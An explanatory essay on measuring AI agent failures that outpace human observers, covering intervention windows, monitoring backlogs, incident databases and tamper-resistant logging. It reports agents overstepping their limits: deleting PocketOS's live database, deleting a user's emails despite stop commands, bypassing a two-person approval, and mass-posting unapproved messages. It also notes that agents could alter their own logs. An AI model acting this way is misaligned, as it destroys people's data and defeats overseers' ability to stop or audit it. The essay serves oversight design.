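# Evaluating AI failures that unfold faster than observers can track

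## What makes a failure too fast to observe

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually through software tools. It can run commands, change files or send messages without a person carrying out each step. Its observer is the person or program that is meant to notice when it fails and is able to stop it. Some failures happen faster than the observer can track. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents under test at the AI company OpenAI posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared board that nobody had approved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning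 and collaboration* (2026).

### Too fast to react to, or too much to read

At PocketOS, the harm was complete before even someone watching the right screen could plausibly have seen, understood and stopped it. The message board ran for days, and a person could have read any single message in a few seconds. But messages arrived faster than one reader could get through them, so the one that mattered might have gone unread for hours.

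The two problems are worth separating because they need different remedies. A compulsory ten-minute wait before any deletion would have given PocketOS a chance to intervene, but a hundred people watching its database would have had no more time than one. A few extra readers make a real difference to a message board, whereas delaying every message by ten minutes would only have given its readers the same backlog later.

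A slow failure that nobody happens to see is different from both problems. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Two hours is ample time to react, and nothing suggests that the volume of activity kept people from noticing.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in its classification of 695 publicly reported incidents. Its category "no timely intervention" covers visible failures that leave no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it takes effect, while "failure goes undetected" covers errors that nobody notices before they affect later actions or people. These categories only partly correspond to speed. "No timely intervention" also includes an agent that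 exported 45,000 customer records because no approval step prevented it, and that export was not necessarily quick. The scheme also has no category for volume. An alarming message left unread among 70,000 others would presumably count as undetected, even though it was visible.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of a failure and the moment its harm takes effect. An observer loses the window when it is shorter than the delays in responding, added together:

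*W* < *N* + *D* + *A* + *S*

Here *W* is the window, *N* the delay in noticing the sign, *D* the delay in deciding what to do, *A* the time needed to give the stop command, and *S* the time the command needs to take effect.

Nuclear engineers have made this comparison for years. In one analysis published by the NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, engineers used a computer model of a pressurised water reactor to find how late an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria. They subtracted the time the operator needed from this "time window" to get the spare time. A separate review for the NRC divides the human response more finely, into detecting and noticing, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. In the formula above, understanding falls partly under *N* and partly under *D*, and teamwork can lengthen any term when one person notices and another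 has the authority to stop.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They argue that live human oversight works only where the supervisor understands the system and can step in before the damage appears. Whether the supervisor can step in in time depends on how fast the system and its harm unfold compared with human attention and reaction time. Their example of a system too fast for live supervision is a car's fuel injection, which engineers govern with limits set in advance. Researchers who study automated trading use human reaction time as a threshold for much the same reason. Manheim and Homewood also doubt that anyone can understand code changes to a complex system well enough to supervise them as they happen, since even its developers often cannot foresee the effects. In such a case *D* may be hours, however quickly the change appears on a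 screen.

The last term, *S*, is easy to forget. Wang and colleagues describe a user who saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone. She had noticed and decided quickly enough to save some of the messages, but the commands had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, more than 200 messages had been permanently deleted.

Noticing also includes a delay from the monitoring display. If the display refreshes every *P* seconds, a sign of failure doesn't appear on screen until the next refresh, which adds between zero and *P* seconds to *N*. The average added delay is *P*/2 if the failure's timing is unrelated to the refresh.

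An example with invented figures shows how much a display's refresh interval can matter. An observer needs 2 seconds to recognise a problem on the screen, 3 to decide and 1 to stop it, for a total of 6 seconds. The harm takes effect 9 seconds after the first sign. If the screen refreshes every 10 seconds, the whole response takes between 6 and 16 seconds, and the observer succeeds only if the sign appears no more than 3 seconds before the next refresh, or about three times in ten. If it refreshes every second, the response takes at most 7 seconds, so the observer always succeeds. Any interval up to 3 seconds would be short enough. If the harm took effect after 5 seconds, no display would help, because the observer alone needs 6.

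The example is not a reconstruction of the PocketOS deletion, whose window could have been shorter or longer than nine seconds. According to the founder's post, which Raj quotes in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent deleted everything with a single request to the company's cloud provider, with no confirmation step. If nobody could cancel that request, the window closed when the agent sent it. But the founder also wrote that the agent had first searched for an access credential and found one in an unrelated file. An observer who took that search as a warning would have had a longer window. Anyone measuring a window therefore has to define the first visible sign beforehand, because the measured length depends on that choice.

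### A sum for reading

Whether an observer can keep up with the message board depends on how fast items are posted and how fast a person reads. The board received 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, a span of roughly 125 hours, or about 560 items an hour. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or 14,280 words an hour. One reader can keep up if the average item is no longer than about 25 words.

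If messages average 30 words, a figure chosen for illustration, each hour brings 16,800 words, which take about 71 minutes to read. Someone reading the messages in order falls nearly 11 minutes further behind every hour, and after reading for 24 hours straight has more than four hours of reading left. The whole collection would take 147 hours to read, or about eighteen eight-hour working days.

These figures overstate how well a person could keep up. Brysbaert's rate is for ordinary prose, but the agents wrote many messages as dense strings of abbreviations and code names. Files may be far longer than 30 words, and traffic at the peak on 11 July was well above average. Understanding what a message means alongside a thousand others also takes more than reading it.

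The sum also covers backlogs, because a backlog delays noticing and so adds to *N*. It grows for as long as messages arrive faster than the observer reads them. Unlike the nine-second case, where *W* is too small, an attack that takes hours to prepare can leave a long window. The observer may still miss it because the warning is four hours down the queue, which makes *N* too large.

### What to measure

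To compare two systems, or two ways of supervising the same system, an evaluator needs more detail than the label "fast". Five quantities cover most of what matters.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time to first harm | From the first visible sign to the first harmful effect |
| Time to detection | From the first visible sign to the moment the observer recognises a failure |
| Time to stop | From detection to the moment the harmful actions cease |
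| Harm per unit of time | Records deleted, money moved or messages sent per second while the failure runs |
| Reversible share | The fraction of the harm that someone can undo, with the deadline and cost of undoing it |

The time to first harm is the intervention window for the earliest damage. Many failures do their damage gradually, though, so a late stop can still prevent some of it. In another invented case, an agent deletes 900 records at 100 a second, starting at the first visible sign. The observer from the earlier example cannot save the first record. With a 1-second refresh, the stop takes effect after 6 to 7 seconds and saves 200 to 300 records. With a 10-second refresh, it saves between 0 and 300. If a backup can restore 80 per cent of the deleted records, the permanent loss is at most 180 records even with the slower display, compared with 600 to 700 with the faster display and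 no backup. Money spent on faster displays might therefore do more good elsewhere, such as on backups.

Duration alone can also mislead in the other direction, because a failure that lasts long enough to be interrupted can still do serious damage first. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation against another coding agent, and the headline figures average about 466 files a second. If the deletion ran at a steady pace, the observer with the 10-second display would have stopped it within 16 seconds, with roughly 7,500 files gone and 40,000 intact.

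Reversibility is harder to determine than the clock readings. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent communications as irreversible, and work in a sealed test environment as reversible. This is a sensible rough guide to where monitoring matters most, but Manheim and Homewood point out that banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment if they catch it in time. The same transaction may therefore be reversible this afternoon but not next week, which is why the table includes a deadline.

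Averages can also mislead. In the first example, the observer with the 10-second display takes 11 seconds on average, which suggests that a harm arriving in nine seconds can never be stopped, yet three attempts in ten succeed. An average can also hide a rare disaster. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would look respectable on average. It also scores the frequency of violations separately from their severity. None of its twelve measures covers when harm arrives or when a stop takes effect, so an evaluator would have to add those timings.

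### Logs, transcripts, replays and simulations

Most of these quantities come from records that people study afterwards. A log is a timestamped record of events that a system writes as it runs. For example, a database might log each deletion, who requested it and when. A transcript records one agent's run, including its actions, their results and, if the developer keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. Logs are the better source for when harm took effect, since they come from the affected system. A transcript can show what the agent was attempting and often contains the earliest sign of trouble.

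A replay plays back a fixed record of events at any speed. At a tenth of the original speed, a nine-second failure lasts a minute and a half, long enough to examine each recorded step. Evaluators can also measure time to detection by playing the replay at full speed to people who do not know what is coming. A replay cannot show what the agent would have done if someone had tried to stop it, because the agent is not running during the replay.

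An evaluator who wants to press the stop button at different moments and see what follows needs an environment that reacts. A simulation is an artificial environment in which agents act and their surroundings respond, with a clock that the evaluator controls. But if the evaluator slows the clock so that people can watch, the agents may behave differently than they would at full speed, and the failure under study may not occur.

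### Automated observers

If a person needs six seconds to respond and the harm takes five, the response has to be automatic. According to its GlobalSpec catalogue entry, the American nuclear standard ANS-58.8 sets minimum response times for operators, which designers use to decide whether a safety action may depend on a person or must be automatic.

The counterpart for AI agents is real-time failure detection, Partnership on AI's term for automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. A program can check each action as it arrives and read far more quickly than a person, which cuts *N*. If it has authority to halt the agent, it cuts *D* and *A* too. It can also hold an action back until the check is complete, so that the action can't cause harm before then. If it can only raise an alarm, the full human delays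 still apply.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen a model's outputs for policy violations, at one point added 23 per cent to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the light check flagged. But suspicious actions now pass through both checks, and the combined delay counts against the window.

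An automated observer can also leave people with too much to read, the problem it was meant to solve. If a program screens the 560 messages an hour from the earlier calculation and wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, it raises about eleven false alarms an hour. At five minutes each, checking them takes one reviewer about 56 minutes. Setting the program to flag fewer messages would save the reviewer time, but more real failures would get through. METR's investigators gave much of their reading to AI agents because of the volume, and METR described those agents as often unreliable.

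An evaluator can test such a program by planting known failures among ordinary activity and recording how many the program misses, how long it takes to detect and stop the rest, and how many false alarms it raises. The test needs to run at the speed and volume of real use, because those conditions are what made the program necessary.

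## Incidents in which nobody had time to act

Two open repositories collect public reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. The AIAAIC repository held 2,249 records on 17 June 2026, and the AI Incident Database held 1,505. Wang and colleagues started from all 3,754 and narrowed them to the 695 incidents used in their classification.

### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

Many reports about agents do not use the word "agent" in their titles, so the researchers also looked up incidents involving any of 98 agent products and collected every record the repositories had tagged "agentic", in addition to searching titles for "agent" and "bot". This gave them 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They checked each one against its linked news reports and rejected 255. Of these, 135 did not concern an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm did not arise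 between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

Two of the researchers separately screened the same 50 candidates and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Their kappa was 0.85. To build the categories, the pair described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 kinds of failure. Both then coded the same 139 incidents, with a kappa of 0.95 for the agent's autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure. These are good scores, though for the rarer kinds they rest on few examples. If the 139 incidents resembled the rest, only about 12 of them were cases in which nobody had time to intervene.

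When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed nearly 230 incidents, and the 695 it found are about three quarters of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the classification.

### What the sixty cases have in common

The study classifies 60 of the 695 incidents as "no timely intervention". In 54 of them, the agent was acting at high autonomy, meaning that it took the lead while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed. Those 54 make up 22 per cent of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, while the other six make up about 1 per cent of the 453 low-autonomy incidents.

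The contrast is partly a matter of definition, since a user who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object before anything happens. In most of the six exceptions, the AI's output reached its audience in the same step that produced it. For example, Apple's AI sent a notification naming the winner of a darts championship before the final had been played.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways of losing the chance to intervene at high autonomy. In a "compressed interval", the agent finishes before anyone could reasonably react. With a "missing intervention checkpoint", nothing makes the agent pause for approval. They do not count the two separately, so the study cannot show how many of the 54 were fast failures.

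Imagining the same action at a tenth of the speed helps show whether speed was the reason nobody stopped it. At the financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records, the system logged the export only after the data had left. A slower export would have gone just as unnoticed, so an approval step would have helped the firm more than extra time.

In 42 incidents, 17 of them at high autonomy, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop it or hand it to a person, but did not regain control. Many of the 25 at low autonomy are conversations, such as those in which Replika chatbots continued sexual advances after users had rejected them. In one high-autonomy incident, an Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Technicians are not sent out at machine speed, and the staff had noticed the problem and decided to act, but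 their attempts to stop the bot failed. In the intervention-window formula, the problem was therefore *S*. The 42 incidents may overlap with the 60, because one incident can belong to several categories.

All these figures cover only publicly reported incidents. Wang and colleagues say their counts do not estimate how common any failure is in deployment, and that the record may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Most of their high-autonomy cases are also recent, so comparing them with the low-autonomy cases is partly a comparison of newer systems with older ones.

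The 695 incidents also cannot show how often people intervene in time. When someone stops an agent before it does any damage, there is usually nothing to report, and the screening would have removed the case anyway because no harm occurred.

Coverage is also uneven. One repository had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. The snapshot predates the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The entries also lack much of the information a timing analysis needs. Neither repository records how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether an approval step existed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), on the OpenClaw email deletion, gives a date but no clock times or duration. Applying the formula to a case therefore requires going back to the people and machines involved.

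### PocketOS: a duration without a log

The nine seconds come from PocketOS's founder. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave his account on the social network X more than 30 hours after the deletion. The cloud provider, Railway, published its own version soon afterwards, in which Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained why the request had gone through. Together they give this timeline:

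| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April 2026, afternoon | While working in a test environment, the agent meets a credential problem and goes looking for an access token | Crane's account, without clock times |
| Not stated | The agent sends Railway a single request to delete a storage volume | Both accounts print the request |
| 9 seconds | The deletion is complete | Crane's statement, with no log |
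| Within 10 minutes of the deletion | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X | Crane's statement, which the public post's time stamp could confirm |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data | Crane's statement |
| Later that week | Railway says that it has recovered the database | Abdelwahab's account |

The figure of nine seconds is Crane's recollection. It may be right, but no published log confirms it, and Railway's account gives no duration. Crane wrote his post in the middle of a crisis, and it is not entirely consistent. He quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive and later complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly.

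It is also unclear what the nine seconds cover. Crane elsewhere calls the event "a 9-second API call" (a request from a program to a service). If that is literal, the figure measures only the length of one request and excludes the agent's earlier search for the token.

Abdelwahab writes that the API ran such deletions immediately, with no way to undo them. No observer could therefore have reacted in time once the agent had sent the request. A program that monitored which files the agent opened might have stopped the agent during the search, but only if it treated reading an unrelated file as suspicious, and coding agents presumably often read such files for harmless reasons.

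A delay before the deletion would have been much more dependable, and Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind. The API had no such delay, as a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread from another customer who had lost a database on 13 April. Crane says he noticed the loss and raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time without faster monitoring, provided he could see the pending deletion. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

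Narrower permissions could have blocked the request without any delay. Crane complains that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab says the company already offered tokens limited to one project or environment but had not made that option obvious. If the token had been valid only for the test environment, Railway's system should have refused to delete the live database.

Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name, but an agent could probably do that too. He also suggests approval by text message, which would be harder to get around as long as the agent cannot read the messages.

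Wang and colleagues use PocketOS as their example of a compressed interval, but the missing approval step seems to have mattered at least as much as the speed. Even if the request had taken nine minutes, an observer would have needed a way to cancel it.

According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all its data back, as the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. But on the Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

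### OpenClaw: a stop command with no effect

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini when it kept deleting her email. The main first-hand evidence is her post of 23 February 2026, which PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* quotes. She also published screenshots of the stop commands, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*.

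The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that Yue then connected it to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of its working record to make room for more, and that this removed her instruction. The agent then began deleting emails and continued despite her stop commands until she reached the Mac mini and ended the process there.

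None of these steps has a published time. Yue wrote that she watched the agent "speedrun" her inbox, which suggests that it was fast, but its rate can't be calculated without knowing how long it took. Deleting 200 emails in one minute would mean more than three a second, while deleting them in ten minutes would mean one every three seconds, and a working stop command could then have saved most of them.

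Secondary accounts differ even on the outcome. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports "hundreds". The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them.

For the first few emails, *W* was probably too short for anyone to act. For the rest, the obstacle was *S*. Through the phone, *S* was effectively infinite, and through the Mac mini it included the time she needed to reach the machine. A faster observer sending the same commands through the same channel would have achieved little more. A program on the Mac mini that was able to end the process could have limited the damage to the emails deleted before it reacted.

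Yue had tried to block the action in advance, but only with a written instruction. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition does not work as a boundary. If compaction removed Yue's instruction, the agent could not even weigh it. An email permission that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have worked whether or not the instruction survived.

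Safeguards outside the prompt can fail too. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person approval required for production changes, and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours.

### Tempe: seconds recorded by the car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensor data and cameras. Investigators checked that these recordings agreed with those from the car's Volvo control modules where both covered the same movements.

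| Seconds before impact | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone | Video |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | System data |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and predicts no collision | System data |
| 1.5 | It places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her | System data |
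| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | System data |
| About 1 | The operator looks up | Video |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown | System data |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel | System data |

These times were measured as finely as the recorders' sampling allows, though the glance times are less exact. The 5.6 seconds of detection did little good because each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. Uber had added the one-second hold to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms.

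The car's braking ability gives a rough value for *S*. Police calculated that it could slow at 0.92 g on that road. From 44.8 miles an hour, it would need about 22 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. To stop short of the pedestrian, the car had to begin braking fully at least 1.1 seconds before impact, and slightly earlier in practice because brakes take a moment to build up force.

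An attentive operator had about 4.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian, decide and press the pedal if the pedestrian was visible to her when the radar detected them, but 0.9 seconds if the pedestrian became visible only 2 seconds before impact, when they first appear on the forward video. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found visibility considerably better than the video suggests. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. That conclusion is a judgement, and it depends on when the pedestrian became visible to a human eye, which is the one time in the sequence that no instrument recorded.

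The operator's actual *N* was long because she was looking elsewhere, which gave her the same problem as an observer whose display seldom refreshes. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds.

An earlier alarm from Uber's software would have done little to help the safety driver. If it had sounded as soon as the software recognised the emergency, she would have had about a tenth of a second to respond before full braking had to begin to avoid the collision. She might still have reduced the force of the impact by braking later.

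A faster automatic observer probably would have prevented the collision. The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking straight at a steady speed, so the system may have performed worse in the real situation.

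A compulsory pause would have protected PocketOS, but it has no safe equivalent here. A deletion request can wait 48 hours without causing harm, while Uber's car travelled about 19 metres during the one second that its software suppressed braking.

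## Recording events that are too fast to watch

Investigators could time the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the car recorded its movements and software. For the PocketOS deletion, the public has only the founder's recollection that it took nine seconds. A log would be better evidence, but how much better depends on how the machines recorded what they did.

Suppose an agent on one machine deletes a database that a cloud provider runs on another. To reconstruct the deletion, an investigator needs a log that contains the following.

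| Contents | Purpose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An entry for every action, or readings at short intervals | Establishes what happened and for how long | An action falls between two readings |
| The time of each entry | Gives durations and order | The clocks disagree, or a machine adds the time late |
| A link between each request and its effects | Gives the order across machines | One program influences another without sending a recorded message |
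| The outcome of every attempt, including refusals | Reveals earlier warning signs | The system logs only successes |
| A running number on each entry | Exposes gaps | The system loses events before numbering them |
| A copy that the agent cannot reach | Protects the record from alteration | The agent obtains access to the copy |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls for event logs that cover an agent's tools, its memory and the checks that allow or block each action. With a record of her agent's memory, Summer Yue could have checked whether compaction had removed her instruction not to delete any email.

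### Readings too far apart

Some logs add an entry whenever something happens. Others take readings at fixed intervals and can miss anything shorter than the interval. For example, the event data recorder in most American cars samples the car's speed, accelerator and brake at fixed intervals before a crash, and often its steering too.

Under the rules that the US road safety agency NHTSA set in 2006, a recorder takes two samples a second and keeps the last five seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raises this to ten samples a second over 20 seconds. The agency chose the faster rate because a driver can press and release the brake, or reverse the steering, in less than half a second, which the older recorders can miss.

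The chance of a miss is easy to calculate. If an event lasts *d* seconds, the readings are *I* seconds apart, and the event's timing is unrelated to theirs, the chance that at least one reading catches it is:

*d* / *I*, or 1 if *d* is longer than *I*

At two samples a second, *I* is 0.5 seconds, so a recorder has a 40 per cent chance of catching a 0.2-second tap on the brake. If it misses the tap, the record shows no braking.

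Even if the recorder catches the tap, an investigator can misread it. A single "on" between two "off" readings could come from any braking that lasted less than a second. A driver who pumps the brake exactly twice a second could appear to have held it down throughout, or never to have touched it, depending on when the readings fall. At ten samples a second, two readings normally catch the 0.2-second tap, so the investigator can tell it lasted between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds.

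The recording also has to start early enough. Researchers at Virginia Tech, working for NHTSA, found that five-second recorders missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of crashes at intersections and 88 per cent of crashes in which a car left the road. They estimated that 20 seconds would capture the driver's actions in 90 per cent of cases. Similarly, a log of the PocketOS deletion that began with the deletion request would leave out the agent's search for a token.

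As of October 2026, manufacturers can still sell new cars with the older recorders. The new requirement was due to apply from September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), in effect since 17 June, postponed it. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from September 2028, and the share rises each year, reaching 100 per cent in September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032. No manufacturer has to fit a recorder, although NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have one that meets the original rules.

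Even with ten readings a second, the time recorded for a reading can be wrong by up to a second. The 2024 rule allows a reading labelled "1 second before the crash" to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. The recorder also does not read the brake, steering and other systems at exactly the same moment, and NHTSA concedes that true synchronisation may be impossible. An investigator could therefore know that the driver braked and that the stability control switched on, but not which came first.

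### Clocks that disagree

Ordering events is harder when they happen on different machines, because each machine has its own clock. Clock skew is the difference between the times two clocks show at the same moment.

In the invented deletion, suppose the agent's machine has the correct time and the provider's clock is 50 milliseconds slow. The agent sends its request at 400 milliseconds past the second. It arrives 5 milliseconds later, but the provider's machine records the arrival at 355 milliseconds. An investigator who merges the two logs by time will see the request arriving 45 milliseconds before the agent sent it.

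That result is impossible, so the investigator knows that a clock is wrong. But if the two events had been the agent's request and an unrelated backup finishing on the provider's machine, the logs would still list them in the wrong order, and that order would look plausible.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, found a way to order events without relying on clocks. His 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* defines a relation called "happened before":

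- If two events occur on the same machine, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Under these rules, the agent's search for a token happened before its request, which happened before the deletion, regardless of the clock times. Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. No chain of messages in the log connects them, so neither can have caused the other through those messages.

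To record this order in a log, each machine keeps a counter that it increases with every event and attaches to every message. When a machine receives a message, it raises its own counter above the attached number. The search might be event 1, the request 2, its arrival 3 and the deletion 4. A cause always has a lower number than its effect, but a lower number does not prove that one event caused another, because unrelated events are numbered too.

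An investigator can also use messages to estimate the skew. The request cannot have arrived before the agent sent it, so the provider's clock must be at least 45 milliseconds slow. Suppose the provider then sends a reply at 370 by its own clock, and the agent's machine receives it at 426. The reply cannot have arrived before the provider sent it, so the provider's clock is at most 56 milliseconds slow. If the skew was steady, the investigator now knows it to within 11 milliseconds. That is still too coarse to order two events 5 milliseconds apart that no message connects.

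The method works only if the log covers every way one program can influence another. If one agent writes a file that another later reads, the log must record both the writing and the reading, just as it would record the sending and receipt of a message.

### How accurate the clocks need to be

Financial regulators have set limits on clock error because they often need to determine the sequence of events that no message connects, such as orders from rival firms. The SEC, the US markets regulator, created the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of orders for American shares and options, partly so officials could reconstruct market events.

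If two clocks may each be wrong by up to *e*, their times can differ by up to 2*e*, because one can be fast while the other is slow. The order of two events recorded on different clocks is therefore certain only when their timestamps are more than 2*e* apart. The table applies this to the European and American limits.

| Whose clock | Largest permitted error | Gap needed to be sure of the order |
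|---|---|---|
| EU firms using high-frequency trading programs | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| EU exchanges that take over 1 millisecond to process an order | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| EU traders who deal by voice | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| US brokers | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets the European limits and requires high-frequency traders to record times to a tenth of a microsecond. The limits have applied since 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* gives the limit for American exchanges. The exchanges and other bodies behind the audit trail reviewed the 50-millisecond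 standard for brokers in the CAT NMS Plan's *Clock Synchronization Assessment* (2017) and saw no need to change it.

The brokers' limit was disputed from the start. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, acknowledged that clock precision could affect the order of events in the audit trail, Markets Media reported. Another commissioner, Kara Stein, objected that 50 milliseconds did not fit the speed of trading and compared it to making police officers travel by foot. Her objection seems sound, because an exchange can receive several thousand orders a second, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025). At 5,000 a second, for example, 500 orders arrive within the 100 milliseconds in which two brokers' clocks might put events in the wrong order.

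The Commission matches clock accuracy to the speed of the activity. Voice traders rarely produce several events in the same second, and they often enter a trade some time after agreeing on it, so more accurate clocks would add little. The same reasoning is useful for agents. The message board at OpenAI received an average of about one item every six seconds, so an error of 50 milliseconds would seldom change the order of two posts, but it could easily change the order of the commands that the agents' programs ran.

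European exchanges and traders must also be able to identify the exact point at which their systems timestamp a record, and show that this point stays the same. Otherwise, a precise clock is of limited use. At PocketOS, for example, it is unclear what the nine seconds cover.

### Missing and altered records

A system that records bursts of events can run out of capacity just when a failure is at its fastest. It usually holds new entries in temporary memory until it can save them, and when that memory fills up, it has to discard some entries or make the recorded program wait. If the entries are numbered in order, a jump from 97 to 102 shows that four are missing. But there is no such gap when a machine loses power before saving its last entries, which are often the ones that matter most.

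Car recorders can lose their data in any serious crash, because the impact may cut off the battery. The recorder keeps its readings in temporary memory and needs enough reserve power to save them afterwards. Suppliers told NHTSA that the longer recordings might require larger or additional capacitors, which store this reserve power. This was one reason they wanted more time.

Some events are never recorded. A car recorder saves its data only if the impact passes a set threshold or an airbag deploys. Safety groups and insurers asked NHTSA to change the threshold to cover crashes involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

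Software logs often omit unsuccessful attempts. Suppose an agent tries three access tokens, which the provider's system refuses, and then deletes a database with a fourth. If the provider logs only completed requests, the failure seems to begin with the deletion, and the intervention window appears to be almost zero. If the log also included the refusals, the window might be a minute long. Studies of fast markets have a similar problem when their data omit failed orders.

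A complete record can be enormous, but storing each event can be inexpensive. According to figures on the SEC's website, the Consolidated Audit Trail processed 154 trillion events in 2024 and incurred $135 million in cloud fees, or about 88 cents per million events. A smaller operator would probably pay more per entry, and an agent's entries can be much longer than the record of a share order. Even so, storage cost is a weak reason to leave out refused requests.

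The recorded system may also be able to alter its own record. An agent with full control of a machine can delete the log stored there, and an agent that can edit its transcript can falsify it. This problem also arises in reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Engineers usually protect the log by immediately copying each entry to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. They can also give every entry a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so someone has to keep a recent one elsewhere for comparison.

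Neither measure helps if the agent can submit false entries to begin with, which is another reason to prefer the affected system's log.

### When recording makes a fault disappear

Writing a log entry takes time, and a small delay can change how a program behaves. In *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (1986), Jason Gait found that adding delays to programs that run several processes at once could hide errors in how those processes coordinated. This is the probe effect, a change in a system's behaviour caused by recording or inspecting it.

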